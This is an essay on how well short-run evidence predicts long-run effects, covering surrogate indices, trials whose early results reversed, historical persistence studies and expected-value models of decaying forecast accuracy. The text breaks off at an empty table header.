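### Predicting the long run from the short run

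Economists can estimate long-run effects from what a trial has already measured, rather than by asking people to predict them. The best-known method comes from *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2016). A surrogate is an early outcome that stands in for a later one. For example, doctors use tumour size to judge whether a treatment will help patients live longer. A surrogate index combines many early outcomes into a single prediction.

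Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, explain the method with an imaginary trial that gives cash to the parents of eight-year-olds. The researchers want to know whether more of the children will finish high school at 18, but so far they have seen the children only at the age of 10. They proceed in three stages:

1. They find a separate set of data that follows other children from 10 to 18, and work out how enrolment and test scores at 10 predict finishing school.
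2. They apply this formula to the children in the trial, which gives each child a predicted chance of finishing.
3. They compare the average predicted chance in the treatment group with that in the control group.

Suppose that, in the separate data, a child enrolled at age 10 is 30 percentage points more likely to finish school than one who isn't, and each extra standard deviation in test scores adds 10 percentage points. If the cash raises enrolment by 5 percentage points and test scores by 0.1 standard deviations, the predicted effect on finishing school is 0.05 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.5 percentage points.

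In general, if *S* stands for the early outcomes and *Y* for the later one, the index and the estimated effect are

h(s) = E[*Y* | *S* = s]

estimated effect = E[h(*S*) | treated] − E[h(*S*) | control]

The estimate is right if three assumptions hold. The trial must have assigned the treatment fairly, which a lottery ensures. Early outcomes must predict later ones in the same way in both sets of data. And the treatment must affect the later outcome only through the early outcomes the researchers measured. This condition, which economists call surrogacy, is the hardest to meet. If the cash also made children calmer and more persistent, and this helped them finish school, the calculation would miss part of the benefit.

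Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-run results from one site, Riverside, and used data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego to learn how early employment predicts later employment. They could then estimate the effect on employment over nine years from the first year and a half of outcomes, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement. An estimate from the index can be more precise because the index leaves out later chance events unrelated to the programme.

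Bernard and colleagues gave the method a harder test with nine trials from Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. The treatments included cash, psychotherapy, deworming pills and lessons about HIV, and the final results came 5 to 20 years later. For each trial they hid the late outcomes, estimated the effects from earlier surveys, and compared the estimates with the effects measured in the hidden data.

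The index was usually too low. The average true effect was about 0.105 standard deviations, and most versions of the method underestimated it by 0.05 to 0.06, so their estimates were only about half of the real benefit. The underestimate was greater for larger effects, because the estimate rose on average by only about 0.3 for each 1.0 rise in the true effect.

The researchers suspect that the surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped. The prediction formulas also pulled everyone's expected outcome towards the average, which shrank the difference between the groups. In some of their examples this went so far that the index predicted worse outcomes for the treatment group than for the control group, though the programme had helped. This happened even though the researchers had deliberately picked examples where the index performed well.

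Bernard and colleagues propose treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect, which is too generous for any single programme. With their preferred version of the method, the error averages −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 between cases. If the errors follow a bell curve, the estimate is too high nearly 30% of the time. The underestimate may also reflect a pull towards zero, which Bernard, in the online discussion of *Estimating long-term treatment effects*, called compatible with the results. If so, the index would make a harmful programme look less harmful than it is.

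The index's typical error grew by 0.006 to 0.009 standard deviations for each extra year between the last survey and the outcome, but this could easily be due to chance. Bernard and colleagues warn that their sample may hide a real decline in accuracy. Researchers usually return to a trial after many years because the early results were good and seemed likely to last, and such programmes are the easiest to predict.

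### Help that did harm

The best-known example of a well-meant programme doing harm is the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in the 1930s. It matched 506 boys, most of them poor, in pairs and gave one boy in each pair a counsellor to try to keep him out of trouble. According to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, the counsellors visited the boys at home, took them on trips, tutored them in reading and maths, and helped them go to summer camps.

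Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no difference in crime between the groups. The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men again in the 1970s, when they were in their forties, and found records for 494 of them. Northeastern University reports that men who had received the help were more likely to have committed two or more crimes, to have become alcoholic or mentally ill, and to have died before 35. Yet many of the men told McCord that the programme had helped them, so their opinions would have been a bad surrogate for its effects.

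McCord's result has weaknesses. The trial was small by modern standards, and when researchers compare many outcomes, a few will differ by chance. The boys had been matched in pairs, but McCord's analysis didn't fully preserve the pairs. Still, if chance alone were responsible, some differences would be expected to favour the programme, but the significant ones pointed towards harm. McCord later suspected that the summer camps had caused the harm, since boys with similar problems may have encouraged one another to misbehave there.

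Nobody watching the programme in 1948 or 1956 had evidence of harm. A donor who had waited nearly twenty years for results would have concluded that the programme did neither good nor harm.

Tennessee's free preschool program for four-year-olds from poor families had positive early results but negative later ones. When too many families applied, schools offered places in random order, so researchers could compare children who had won a place with those who hadn't. The children who attended were ahead at the end of the preschool year, but the others had caught up by the end of the following year.

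In *Effects of a Statewide Pre-Kindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior Through Sixth Grade*, Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022) used school records to follow 2,990 of these children until they were about 12. Those who had won a place scored lower on state tests, and the gap was widest in the final year. They also got into more trouble at school and were more likely to need special education.

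Some of the children who missed out on Tennessee's programme went to other preschools or childcare, some of which may have been better, so the trial doesn't show that preschool in general harms children. We also can't tell from test scores at 12 how the children will do as adults. But anyone who judged the programme by its results after one year would have expected it to raise later test scores, when in fact it lowered them.

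### Gains that faded and gains that lasted

A program's benefits can fade without leaving people worse off. In 2008 Uganda's government gave small groups of young people about $400 per person to start skilled trades. After four years, their earnings were 38% higher than the control group's. Blattman, Fiala and Martinez (2020), in *The Long-Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty*, found that after nine years the control group had caught up in employment, earnings and spending, but the people who received grants still owned more and did more skilled work.

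Someone who predicted in 2012 that the earnings gain would last was wrong, but the grants still did good. Their total effect on income is the sum of the effects in every year, so several years of higher earnings still count even if the difference later falls to zero. The total would be negative only if later losses outweighed the early gains. For a donor who cares about the next decade, fading makes the benefit smaller but still positive. A longtermist has more reason to worry, because she is counting on effects that last.

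Some benefits may only appear to fade because researchers follow up the trials with the largest early estimates. Suppose 100 trials test programmes that all have a true and permanent effect of 0.1, but chance makes some early estimates much higher and others much lower. If researchers follow up only the trials with early estimates above 0.2, they will find later effects of about 0.1 on average and wrongly conclude that the benefits have at least halved.

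Other gains seem to last. Starting in 1998, a project in Kenya gave deworming pills to children at 75 schools, some of which began two or three years before others. *Twenty-Year Economic Impacts of Deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) found that people who had received the extra years of treatment were spending 14% more and earning 13% more per hour two decades later. Men and those treated at an older age gained most.

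Researchers have argued about this trial for years. The project assigned schools by rotating through a list, which is close to random assignment but not the same. Other researchers reanalysed the early data, found mistakes, and doubted some of the reported benefits for school attendance. Trials of mass deworming elsewhere have mostly found small effects on health or none, which makes a large effect on earnings surprising. The 20-year estimates are also imprecise, so the true gain could be much smaller than 14%.

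If the gain is real, it was hard to predict. The original study found that children missed less school but did no better in tests, so someone who used test scores as the only surrogate would have predicted no effect on earnings. Predictions based on early test scores would have been too high in Tennessee and too low in Kenya.

### How often the sign changes

We can't tell how common reversals are from four famous trials. People remember Cambridge-Somerville because its result was shocking. To estimate how often reversals happen, we would need a large set of trials that researchers followed up regardless of their early results.

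The closest thing to such a count comes from technology companies, which run thousands of experiments a year on their users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought the short-run and long-run effects of a change usually have the same sign. They also thought published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because reversals make better stories.

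Microsoft's researchers looked for experiments in which a statistically significant result in one direction later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. This definition of a reversal is demanding because it excludes a benefit that turned into a harm too small to measure reliably.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared a surrogate index's early predictions with Netflix's results after two months, and the conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But about 79% of the two-month results weren't statistically significant, so someone who always predicted "no significant effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. If Netflix had launched every change that the index favoured, the two-month results would have supported 79% of those launches. The index would also have missed 35% of the changes worth launching.

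Where reversals do happen, favoring quality or relevance lowers use at first and raises it later. For a random group of users, Facebook turned off the parts of its ranking system that demoted clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook sent people only the notifications most relevant to them, they spent less time on the site at first and more after a year. YouTube lost 0.5% of viewing time within three weeks of demoting trashy videos, but had more than made up the loss after three months.

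In all three cases, something that grabs people's attention at first makes the service less worth returning to. The experts said reversals are also more common in games that get more money out of players until they leave, and in some pricing experiments. Someone who understood these mechanisms could have suspected a reversal before seeing the long-run data. A donor can likewise ask whether a charity's early gains weaken something that matters later, such as people's trust or their ability to manage without help.

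The companies' experience also helps explain why experts struggled to beat simple benchmarks in Bernard and Schoenegger's study. Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the outcome one cares about, is often hard to improve on. More elaborate methods can do worse. Researchers at the music service Pandora ran a 21-month experiment on advertising and found that methods without randomisation often gave inaccurate estimates of the long-run effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

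These results come from small changes to websites, tested over months or a couple of years, so we can't apply the rate to education or foreign aid. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce even within the industry. Companies tend to stop experiments that are going badly, so they know much less about whether early harm lasts than about whether early benefit does.

### What long trials can't test

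The same kind of selection affects trials of social programmes. *Using RCTs to Estimate Long-Run Impacts in Development Economics* notes that researchers have followed up only a limited number of the many development trials that began after about 2000, though they could realistically follow up many more. A programme that looked useless after two years may never be surveyed again, and then nobody will find out whether it later did good, as deworming seems to have done despite the unchanged test scores, or harm, as in Cambridge-Somerville.

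Trials also measure only what researchers think to ask about, and usually only in participants. A young Ugandan who is given money to open a tailor's shop may take customers from a tailor outside the trial, and deworming one child may protect her neighbours from infection. A donor needs to know whether the total effect, including effects like these, is positive or negative, and the total can remain uncertain even when a trial accurately measures the effect on its participants.

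Most interventions in trials are also small. A few hundred grants won't change a country's wages or politics, but a national programme might. Work meant to prevent a global catastrophe is even harder to test, because it would affect the whole world and leave researchers without a control group.

Finally, no trial has run long enough to provide much evidence about the distant future. The longest of the nine trials in Bernard and colleagues' test ran for 20 years, and Bernard describes the test as one of the medium run. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* projects that uncertainty grows gradually over thousands of years, but even the oldest trials can be used to check less than a century of that projection.

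## What past choices did over generations

Some choices people made centuries ago affected one place but not its neighbours. Economists have used such cases to look for effects that last much longer than any trial. Finding such an effect doesn't show whether anyone foresaw it, and the best evidence on that comes from people who recorded what they hoped to achieve.

### Forced labour in Peru

In a persistence study, a researcher tests whether a past characteristic of many places predicts a much later outcome in the same places. This is hard because places with different histories usually differed to begin with. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) addressed this problem by using an old border.

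From 1573 the Spanish government made over 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. This system, the mita, lasted until 1812. On one side of its border every community had to send men, and on the other side none did. If living standards today change suddenly at the border while everything else changes gradually, the mita is the likely cause. Dell's calculation has roughly this form:

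living standard = γ × mita + f(location) + other factors + chance

Here mita is 1 for districts that sent men and 0 for the rest. The term f(location) accounts for smooth changes in living standards across the map, so γ (gamma) measures only the jump at the border.

Much of the border followed the steep edge of the Andes, where the land and the people also change abruptly, so Dell used only a stretch that cuts across the mountains. There, the two sides had similar elevations and similar shares of households speaking an indigenous language. Their taxes in 1572, which Spanish officials had set according to what each district could afford, were also similar.

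Dell estimated that the mita had lowered household consumption in 2001 by about 25% and raised the share of children with stunted growth by about 6 percentage points. The evidence on stunting is stronger because it comes from a census of schoolchildren's heights, with up to 159,000 children in the sample, while the consumption survey covered fewer than 1,500 households. When Dell let location affect consumption in the most flexible way, the estimated drop in consumption stayed about as large but was no longer statistically significant.

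She attributes the gap to Spain's limits on the growth of large private estates in mita districts, which it imposed to keep workers available for the mines. Elsewhere, estate owners had secure property and political connections, and they used them to get roads built. Mita districts still have worse road connections and more subsistence farmers.

The Crown wanted to bring silver production back to the level of the 1550s and did not intend any of these effects. The viceroy, Francisco Toledo, ordered a detailed inventory of the mines to work out how many conscripts this goal required. Officials knew that forced labour could devastate the population, as it had in the Caribbean. Without knowing anything about roads or estates, a critic in 1573 could have predicted that the mita would harm the communities it took men from. If Dell's estimates are correct, that prediction would still have been right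 about the direction of the effect more than 400 years later.

The total effect is harder to judge because Dell compared neighbouring districts. In *Migration as a channel of persistence of the effects of Peru’s mining mita*, Carpio and Guerrero (2016) found 47% fewer surnames in mita districts today, which they interpret as evidence of past migration. Dell also found signs that people left mita districts while the system was in force.

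Migration alone can create a gap. Suppose two villages each have five families earning 120 and five earning 80, so both average 100. If two of the richer families move from one village to the other, the averages become 95 and about 103, though nobody has become richer or poorer. The border comparison also leaves out the silver's effects on the rest of the world.

### The trouble with neighbours

Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argued that many persistence studies may have mistaken chance patterns for the influence of history. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so incomes are high across some regions and low across others, and a medieval event may also have been concentrated in certain regions. Even if the two are unrelated, the regions where the event was concentrated will often be richer or poorer than the rest by chance. A researcher with data on 200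 towns has far fewer than 200 independent pieces of evidence if each town is much like the towns around it.

Kelly measured the problem with simulated data. He scattered 200 places at random over a square and gave each one two unrelated values, with nearby places getting similar values. Economists usually call a result significant if the estimate is more than about twice its standard error, which should happen by chance only 5% of the time. When the similarity between places died out over a tenth of the square's width, about 20% of the simulated data sets passed this test. When it extended over three tenths, nearly half passed.

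He then examined 27 persistence studies from leading journals and judged only about a quarter of them robust to this problem. For Dell's study, he replaced real consumption with invented values that had the same average and spread but no connection to the mita. In 70% of his simulations, consumption on the two sides of the border differed by at least 28%, the gap in the result he was testing. The 70% figure depends on the distance over which he assumed places resemble each other, which he chose because it looked plausible. In a later paper, *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three simple checks for broad geographical trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

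Conley and Kelly (2024) developed a stricter method and applied it to 30 studies. Only two remained significant at the usual 5% level, one about the Spanish Inquisition and one about folklore. We would expect one or two to pass by chance even if none of the 30 effects were real, so this result gives no sign that the studies as a group had found anything.

But the method would also miss many real effects. For most of the studies, Conley and Kelly divided the map into four large blocks, and with so few blocks an estimate has to be 3.2 times its standard error to count as significant. They say that an insignificant result doesn't show that an effect is absent, and that these data can't establish whether history's influence is overwhelming or trivial. Dell's consumption result had a *p*-value of 0.19, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 19% of the time. Neither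 reanalysis included her larger data set on children's heights.

The two rounds of testing also gave different results for some studies. In Kelly's first test, invented data almost never outperformed a famous 2001 study of colonial institutions by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, but the study failed the stricter test. Each round used a different calculation from the original papers, so a single failure is weak evidence against any one paper.

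### What the defenders can still claim

The economist Hans-Joachim Voth, several of whose studies Kelly tested, disputes the critiques. In *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* (2020), he concludes that persistence is real and that researchers should now study how it works and when it breaks down. He also criticizes some of the field, especially studies that link a modern outcome to something very different in the distant past. He finds studies that follow the same trait over time more convincing, since parents can pass on attitudes to their children.

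Studies of migrants avoid much of Kelly's objection because they compare people who now live in the same place. Voth describes research showing that the birth rates of immigrants' children reflect those of their parents' home countries. Another study found that Africans who had moved away were less trusting if they came from areas that had suffered more from slave raiding. These studies are good evidence that families carry traits from one place to another, but the evidence is most direct for one or two generations. Voth says it isn't clear how long attitudes can last this way.

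In *Persistence: A Critical Review* (2021), Jaime Sevilla reanalysed seven well-known papers and found moderate evidence that they had identified lasting causal effects. He rated the evidence for a long-term correlation as strong in one paper, moderate in five and weak in one. The paper with strong evidence linked the medieval Church to modern individualism, but it did not quantitatively test whether the Church was the cause. In a paper on the slave trade and African incomes, the causal effect disappeared once he allowed for how prosperous each area had been beforehand.

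Sevilla pooled the causal estimates and expects a difference of one standard deviation in a historical event to typically cause a difference of 0.11 standard deviations today. An effect of that size accounts for only about 1% of the variation between places (0.11 squared). Even this may be too high, because the papers he averaged had become well known for finding an effect.

Both sides now seem to accept that researchers must account for geography. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026), co-written by one of the field's main defenders, provides software that tests for an extreme form of resemblance between places and corrects for it. Other economists can use it to check for the kind of error that Kelly described.

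None of this establishes how fast effects fade, which Sevilla calls an open question. Voth reports that countries' incomes in 1500 account for 20% of the variation in their incomes in 1998. This suggests that effects fade slowly, though some of the correlation may come from features nobody chose, such as a good coastline, that influenced incomes at both dates.

Some effects also disappear and come back. Voth describes a study of Austrian towns that Ottoman armies attacked in the 16th and 17th centuries. For most of the 20th century these towns voted much like others. In 2005 the far-right Freedom Party began campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union, and the party's support then rose more in these towns than elsewhere. A researcher who checked in 1990 would have concluded that the effect had faded. Broadstreet's *Time-varying persistence* argues more generally that whether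 history seems to matter depends on when we look.

### Franklin's 200-year plan

Benjamin Franklin tried to shape the distant future, unlike most of the people covered by persistence studies. In 1789 he added a section to his will that left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, with instructions for the next 200 years. Each town would lend the money at 5% interest to young married tradesmen. Franklin expected each fund to hold £131,000 after a century, when the town would spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century. He expected each fund to hold £4,061,000 at the end of that second century, to be shared between the town and its state.

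When the trusts ended around 1990, Boston's held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's over $2 million. Franklin had projected about $18 million for each, at the exchange rate of his day, about $4.44 to the pound. Boston's trust reached a little over a quarter of that and Philadelphia's roughly an eighth.

Franklin's arithmetic was correct, since £1,000 growing at 5% a year becomes about £131,500 after a century. But a small error in the growth rate makes a large difference over that time. At 4% the fund would reach only about £50,500, and after 200 years without withdrawals it would hold less than a sixth of what it would at 5%. Franklin also assumed there would always be enough young tradesmen who had served an apprenticeship and wanted a loan. But factories replaced many of the workshops that trained them, and Boston's managers put much of the money into a life insurance company instead.

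Franklin got the broad outline right. His trusts for Boston and Philadelphia both survived for two centuries, through the Civil War and the Great Depression, and both paid for things the cities could use, including a technical college in Boston. Franklin had doubted that the plan would run for so long without interruption. The two funds started with the same sum and nearly the same instructions, but one ended up more than twice as large as the other, so a good deal depended on later managers.

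We can't measure how much difference the bequests made. Without them, Franklin's heirs would probably have had the money, Boston might have built a technical college anyway, and the borrowers might have found loans elsewhere. The final balance is also not all benefit, because a town that leaves money in a fund for 200 years gives up what it could have done with it earlier. The bequests probably did more good than harm, since affordable loans and a college usually help people, but we have no record of Boston without Franklin's money to check this against.

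### Oaks for a navy of steel

In 1830 the Swedish navy planted more than 300,000 oaks on the island of Visingsö to supply timber for future warships. According to FARSIGHT, a magazine about futures studies, the trees were ready in the 1970s, long after shipbuilders had switched to iron and steel, and the navy never used them for ships. The magazine blames the planners for failing to consider the Industrial Revolution.

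In 1830 the navy correctly predicted that planting acorns on the island would produce a forest of mature oaks about 140 years later, and it could also be confident that the forest wouldn't be there otherwise. But it misjudged the forest's value, which depended on what other people would invent in the meantime. The oaks resemble Tarsney's buried object, whose survival for a million years is easy to predict but unimportant. Unlike in Tarsney's example, though, the navy had good reason in 1830 to think the trees would matter.

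Planting the oaks was not obviously a mistake. A navy that expects to need oak in 140 years has to plant it now, and if steel ships had never come, the planners would now look wise. The plan failed at its stated purpose without doing any obvious harm. To know whether Sweden lost by it overall, we would have to compare the use people have made of the forest with what the island's land and the navy's money could otherwise have produced.

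### The treaty against nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is a more hopeful example. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By 2025 only nine had them. Supporters of the treaty often cite this as a success of long-range planning.

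Kennedy's warning is a poor baseline because he was describing what might happen if governments did nothing, partly to persuade them to act. The low number of nuclear states could mean that he was right about the danger and governments averted it, or that he was too pessimistic all along.

Comparing members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members doesn't show whether the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, because countries chose whether to join. A government with no interest in a bomb gives up little by signing. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Many members were also under American protection, so they had less need of their own weapons. The nuclear experts Tetlock studied could forecast fairly well which countries would arm themselves,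 but their forecasts don't show how many more would have done so without the treaty.

There are still reasons to think the treaty reduced the number of nuclear states, though they don't show by how many. Inspections make a secret programme harder to hide, and a government is less tempted to build a bomb if it trusts that its neighbours aren't building one. Whether the treaty also made nuclear war less likely is disputed, because a few scholars, most famously Kenneth Waltz, have argued that the spread of nuclear weapons would discourage war. The treaty is also less than 60 years old, so it can't yet show that anyone foresaw an effect lasting for centuries.

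### Which cases we get to see

There is better evidence that actions have lasting effects than that people can foresee them. Dell's study and the better migrant studies give some reason to believe that the past still influences how people live. Of the deliberate plans, Franklin's came closest to succeeding as he foresaw, but he overestimated the final sum by a factor of at least three. The Swedish navy correctly predicted that its forest would grow, but did not foresee what it would be useful for.

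We can't tell from a handful of famous cases how often either kind of effect occurs, because events that left no trace get too little attention. Economists tend to start from something striking in the present and look for its origins, and a study that finds nothing is harder to publish. The exceptions include studies of wartime bombing, which found that half a century later the most heavily bombed parts of Japan and Vietnam were no poorer or more sparsely populated than the rest. Thorstad uses these studies in *The scope of longtermism* to argue that lasting effects are rare. Franklin's trusts are famous partly because they survived. Other people must have left money for the distant future in funds that went bankrupt or that later officials spent on something else, and few historians write about those funds.

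Selection can also hide effects that lasted. A persistence study compares places that an event affected with places that it didn't, so it can't detect a change that spread everywhere. If the abolition of slavery permanently changed what people in every country consider acceptable, researchers have no unaffected country to use as a comparison. The effects of preventing a disaster are also hard to detect, because historians can't study a war that a treaty prevented.

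Selection can also bias the record of foresight in both directions. The oaks make a good story because the planners were so wrong. Planners who were right attract less notice, because a prediction that has come true can seem too obvious to mention. Many people who hoped to help later generations also never wrote down what they expected. But someone who searches old documents for foresight will find some lucky guesses, as with old technology forecasts.

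A fairer test would select plans without regard to how famous they later became. Historians could take every will in one city between 1780 and 1820 that set up a fund for future generations, record what each donor expected, and trace what happened to all the money. This would show how often such plans survive and do what their donors intended. It wouldn't show what the city would have been like without them, unless the funds that went ahead had been chosen almost at random.

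## Models that turn falling accuracy into expected value

Franklin's 200-year plan is one of the longest forecasts that anyone has compared with the results, and most scored forecasts looked less than 25 years ahead. Anyone who wants to count effects thousands or millions of years from now therefore has to extrapolate. Duncan Webb proposed one model for doing this, and David Rhys Bernard estimated it from trials. Tarsney built another. Both models compare how fast our ability to predict an action's effects shrinks with how fast the stakes grow.

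*When Decay Meets Stakes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple model that multiplies the stakes at each distance into the future by the reliability of forecasts at that distance. Suppose reliability falls by about 5% a year. If the stakes grow with the square of time, the product peaks after 40 years and then falls towards zero. If the stakes grow by 3% a year and reliability falls by only 2%, the product rises forever. These rates are made up for illustration, so the calculation shows only how much the result depends on them.

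The essay responds to "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?", a chapter by Bernard and Eva Vivalt in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves and colleagues. According to the essay, Bernard and Vivalt find that near-term forecasts can be informative but become fragile when people apply them to new settings. The essay proposes scoring forecasts over five or ten years to measure how fast they lose their value, before anyone relies on longer ones. Bernard had already tried to measure this loss for forecasts of the effects of aid programmes.

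### How much weight a distant forecast deserves

Imagine a donor with a forecast of how much good a programme will do in each future year. In Webb's model, each forecast equals the true benefit plus an error, and the errors tend to be larger for later years. The donor also has a prior, which is the range of effects she considered likely before she saw any forecast. Webb makes the prior a bell curve centred on zero, so she starts out thinking that harm and benefit are equally likely. Once she sees the forecast, she moves her estimate part of the way from zero towards it:

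expected benefit in year *t* = w(t) × forecast for year *t*

w(t) = σ² / (σ² + *kt*)

Here σ² is the variance of the prior (its standard deviation squared), and *kt* is the variance of the forecast error, which grows by *k* every year. A forecast of the immediate effect has no error and gets a weight of 1. When the error's variance has grown as large as the prior's, the weight is one half.

In the Rethink Priorities post, Bernard estimated both numbers from eight of the trials that he and his colleagues had used to test the surrogate index, which predicts late results from early ones. He set σ² at 0.054, the variance of the measured long-run effects, so a typical effect lies within about 0.23 standard deviations of zero. To find *k*, he added 0.047 to each of the index's predictions, because they were usually too low, and compared predictions of the same result made different numbers of years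 ahead. The squared error grew by 0.0009 for each extra year.

With these values, the weight is 60/(60 + *t*). It falls to a half after 60 years, a tenth after 540 and a hundredth after 5,940. Bernard's table, which seems to use unrounded inputs, gives 561 years for a tenth and 6,168 for a hundredth. So if a forecast promises 100 units of benefit every year, the donor should count on only 10 units in year 561. (The introduction to Rethink Priorities' post says 1,600 years, which fits neither the table nor the formula.)

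The weight falls slowly enough that the distant future always counts for something, but it counts for much less than its length suggests. The weights for the first century add up to the equivalent of about 60 years at full value, and those for the first million years add up to about 600. A programme that promises the same yearly benefit for a million years instead of a century is therefore worth only about ten times as much, although it lasts 10,000 times as long.

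### How firm is the estimate?

The yearly increase of 0.0009 has a standard error of 0.0011 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.0013 to 0.0031. The data are therefore compatible with forecasts that lose no accuracy, which would keep the weight at 1 forever, and with errors that grow more than three times as fast as Bernard's best estimate.

Twenty years of data also can't show whether the error's variance grows at a constant rate. Bernard tried one curve on which the growth speeds up (with *t* to the power of 1.5) and one on which it slows down (with *t* to the power of two thirds). The table gives his results. Its last column, derived from the same formulas, converts a benefit forecast to last a million years into the equivalent number of years at full weight.

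| How the error's variance grows | Years until the weight is 10% | Years until it is 1% | Value of a million years of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily, best estimate | 561 | 6,168 | about 600 years |
| Steadily, top of the confidence interval | 158 | 1,735 | about 190 years |
| Faster and faster | 68 | 337 | about 40 years |
| More and more slowly | 13,276 | 484,318 | about 16,000 years |

On the accelerating curve, even an endless future is worth only about 40 years, so a donor would have little reason to consider effects beyond her lifetime. On the slowing curve, the distant future could easily dominate her decision. Bernard did not estimate either curve from data.

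Part of the gap between the curves comes from how he drew them. They all give the same error after one year, but by year 20, the longest horizon in the trials, the accelerating curve implies more than four times the variance of the straight line. If the curves matched at 20 years instead, the weight would reach 10% between about 185 and 3,000 years. That range is narrower, but forecasts could still become nearly useless within a few generations or take a few thousand years to do so.

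The choice of prior matters more as forecasts get worse. In the far future the forecast has almost no weight, so the donor's estimate is nearly all prior, and it approaches zero only because the prior averages zero. Bernard defends this starting point for an intervention picked at random, partly because most social programmes don't work. But he says that a donor choosing from a list that others have already screened should start higher. If she expected even a small benefit in every future year before seeing any forecast, the total would grow without limit. The model therefore assumes, rather than shows, that distant effects average out at zero.

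The model also uses the same prior variance for every year. At 540 years the weight is 10%, but a prior variance ten times larger would raise it to about 53%, and one ten times smaller would lower it to about 1%. Bernard thinks the variance probably grows with time, since we know even less at the start about distant effects than about near ones. A commenter on his post argued that it should shrink, because an action can change the world far more ten years from now than ten million years from now. If the commenter is right, the weight falls faster than in Bernard's table.

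Bell curves are another convenient simplification. They make extreme effects almost impossible, but most of the value of work against catastrophes comes from extreme outcomes. A very large forecast can keep most of its weight if the prior allows for more extreme effects than a bell curve does, but the donor should mostly ignore it if extreme forecasting errors are more common than extreme effects. Bernard also mentions people who expect AI to go either very well or very badly, whose prior has two peaks.

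Webb's formula may also discount some estimates twice. The surrogate index is a purely statistical forecast, but an estimate of the value of preventing extinction usually depends on the judgement of whoever made it. If that person has already lowered the estimate out of caution, the formula would partly repeat that reduction.

Bernard calls it heroic to assume that the trend continues indefinitely. His calculation is most useful for showing what would follow from a given rate of decline, if researchers had measured that rate well and knew that it applied to the work in question.

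### How long a difference lasts

Bernard acknowledges that his model may not suit work to prevent catastrophes. If someone prevents a pandemic that would have ended civilization, the benefit can continue without fading until some other disaster ends civilization. Tarsney built his model around this kind of benefit.

He considers projects that try to put the world into a good state that it would otherwise have missed. The value of such a project depends on four conditions:

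1. Importance: the good state is significantly better than its opposite.
2. Tractability: we can significantly raise the chance that the world will be in the good state.
3. Persistence: a world in the good state tends to stay there.
4. Complement persistence: a world in the opposite state would have tended to stay there too.

Complement persistence is easy to overlook. A campaigner who gets a law passed in 2030 has gained only ten years if parliament would have passed it in 2040 anyway. Preventing human extinction meets this condition well because extinction is so hard to reverse. Tarsney expects reforms of institutions and values to meet it less well, since later generations can undo them or arrive at them without our help.

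He combines persistence and complement persistence into one number, *r*, the yearly rate of events that wipe out the difference the project made. Suppose a donor's money saves civilization in the year 2900. If a war destroys it in 5000, nothing after that date counts as a benefit of her gift. Suppose instead that without her gift humans would have died out in 2900, but another intelligent species would have evolved ten million years later. From then on there would have been a civilization with or without her gift, so it would no longer make a difference.

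If such events happen at random at a constant rate *r*, the chance that none has happened by time *t* is e^(−rt). If *r* is one in 10,000 a year, there is an even chance that the difference will have disappeared within about 6,900 years. Economists use the same formula to discount future benefits, but Tarsney uses it to account for these events, not because he cares less about later people.

### Staying on Earth or settling the stars

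Tarsney's figure of 10,000 years of healthy life for $1 million of public health spending is based on a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000. At that cost, $1 million would save about 333 lives, and Tarsney counts 30 healthy years for each.

Tarsney makes a cautious estimate of what the same million dollars would achieve if it paid for research to reduce the risk of extinction. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, the chance of surviving those years would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars hires about ten people for a year, or two trillionths of all that labour. Its share of the one percentage point is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion. He calls this increase in the probability of survival *p*.

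In his steady-state version, people never leave the solar system, and Earth supports 6 billion healthy life-years every year for up to 500 million years. The expected benefit is

*p* × (life-years per year) × ∫ e^(−rt) dt

where the integral adds up the chances that the difference has survived to each later time. Multiplying *p* by 6 billion gives 0.00012 life-years, so the million dollars buys about one extra hour of healthy life for each year that the difference lasts. To match the 10,000 life-years from public health, it would have to last about 83 million years. The rate *r* would therefore have to be below about 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney considers this very demanding, because another intelligent species might well evolve on Earth sooner than that.

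In the other version, people start to settle other stars in the year 3022 and spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million people. The number of stars they reach grows with the cube of the time since then, at least until they have filled the Milky Way, so the stakes rise steeply while the chance that the difference survives falls. The table converts Tarsney's results into healthy life-years to compare them with the 10,000 from public health.

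| Nullifying events per year (*r*) | Average wait for one | Benefit if people stay on Earth | Benefit if they settle the stars |
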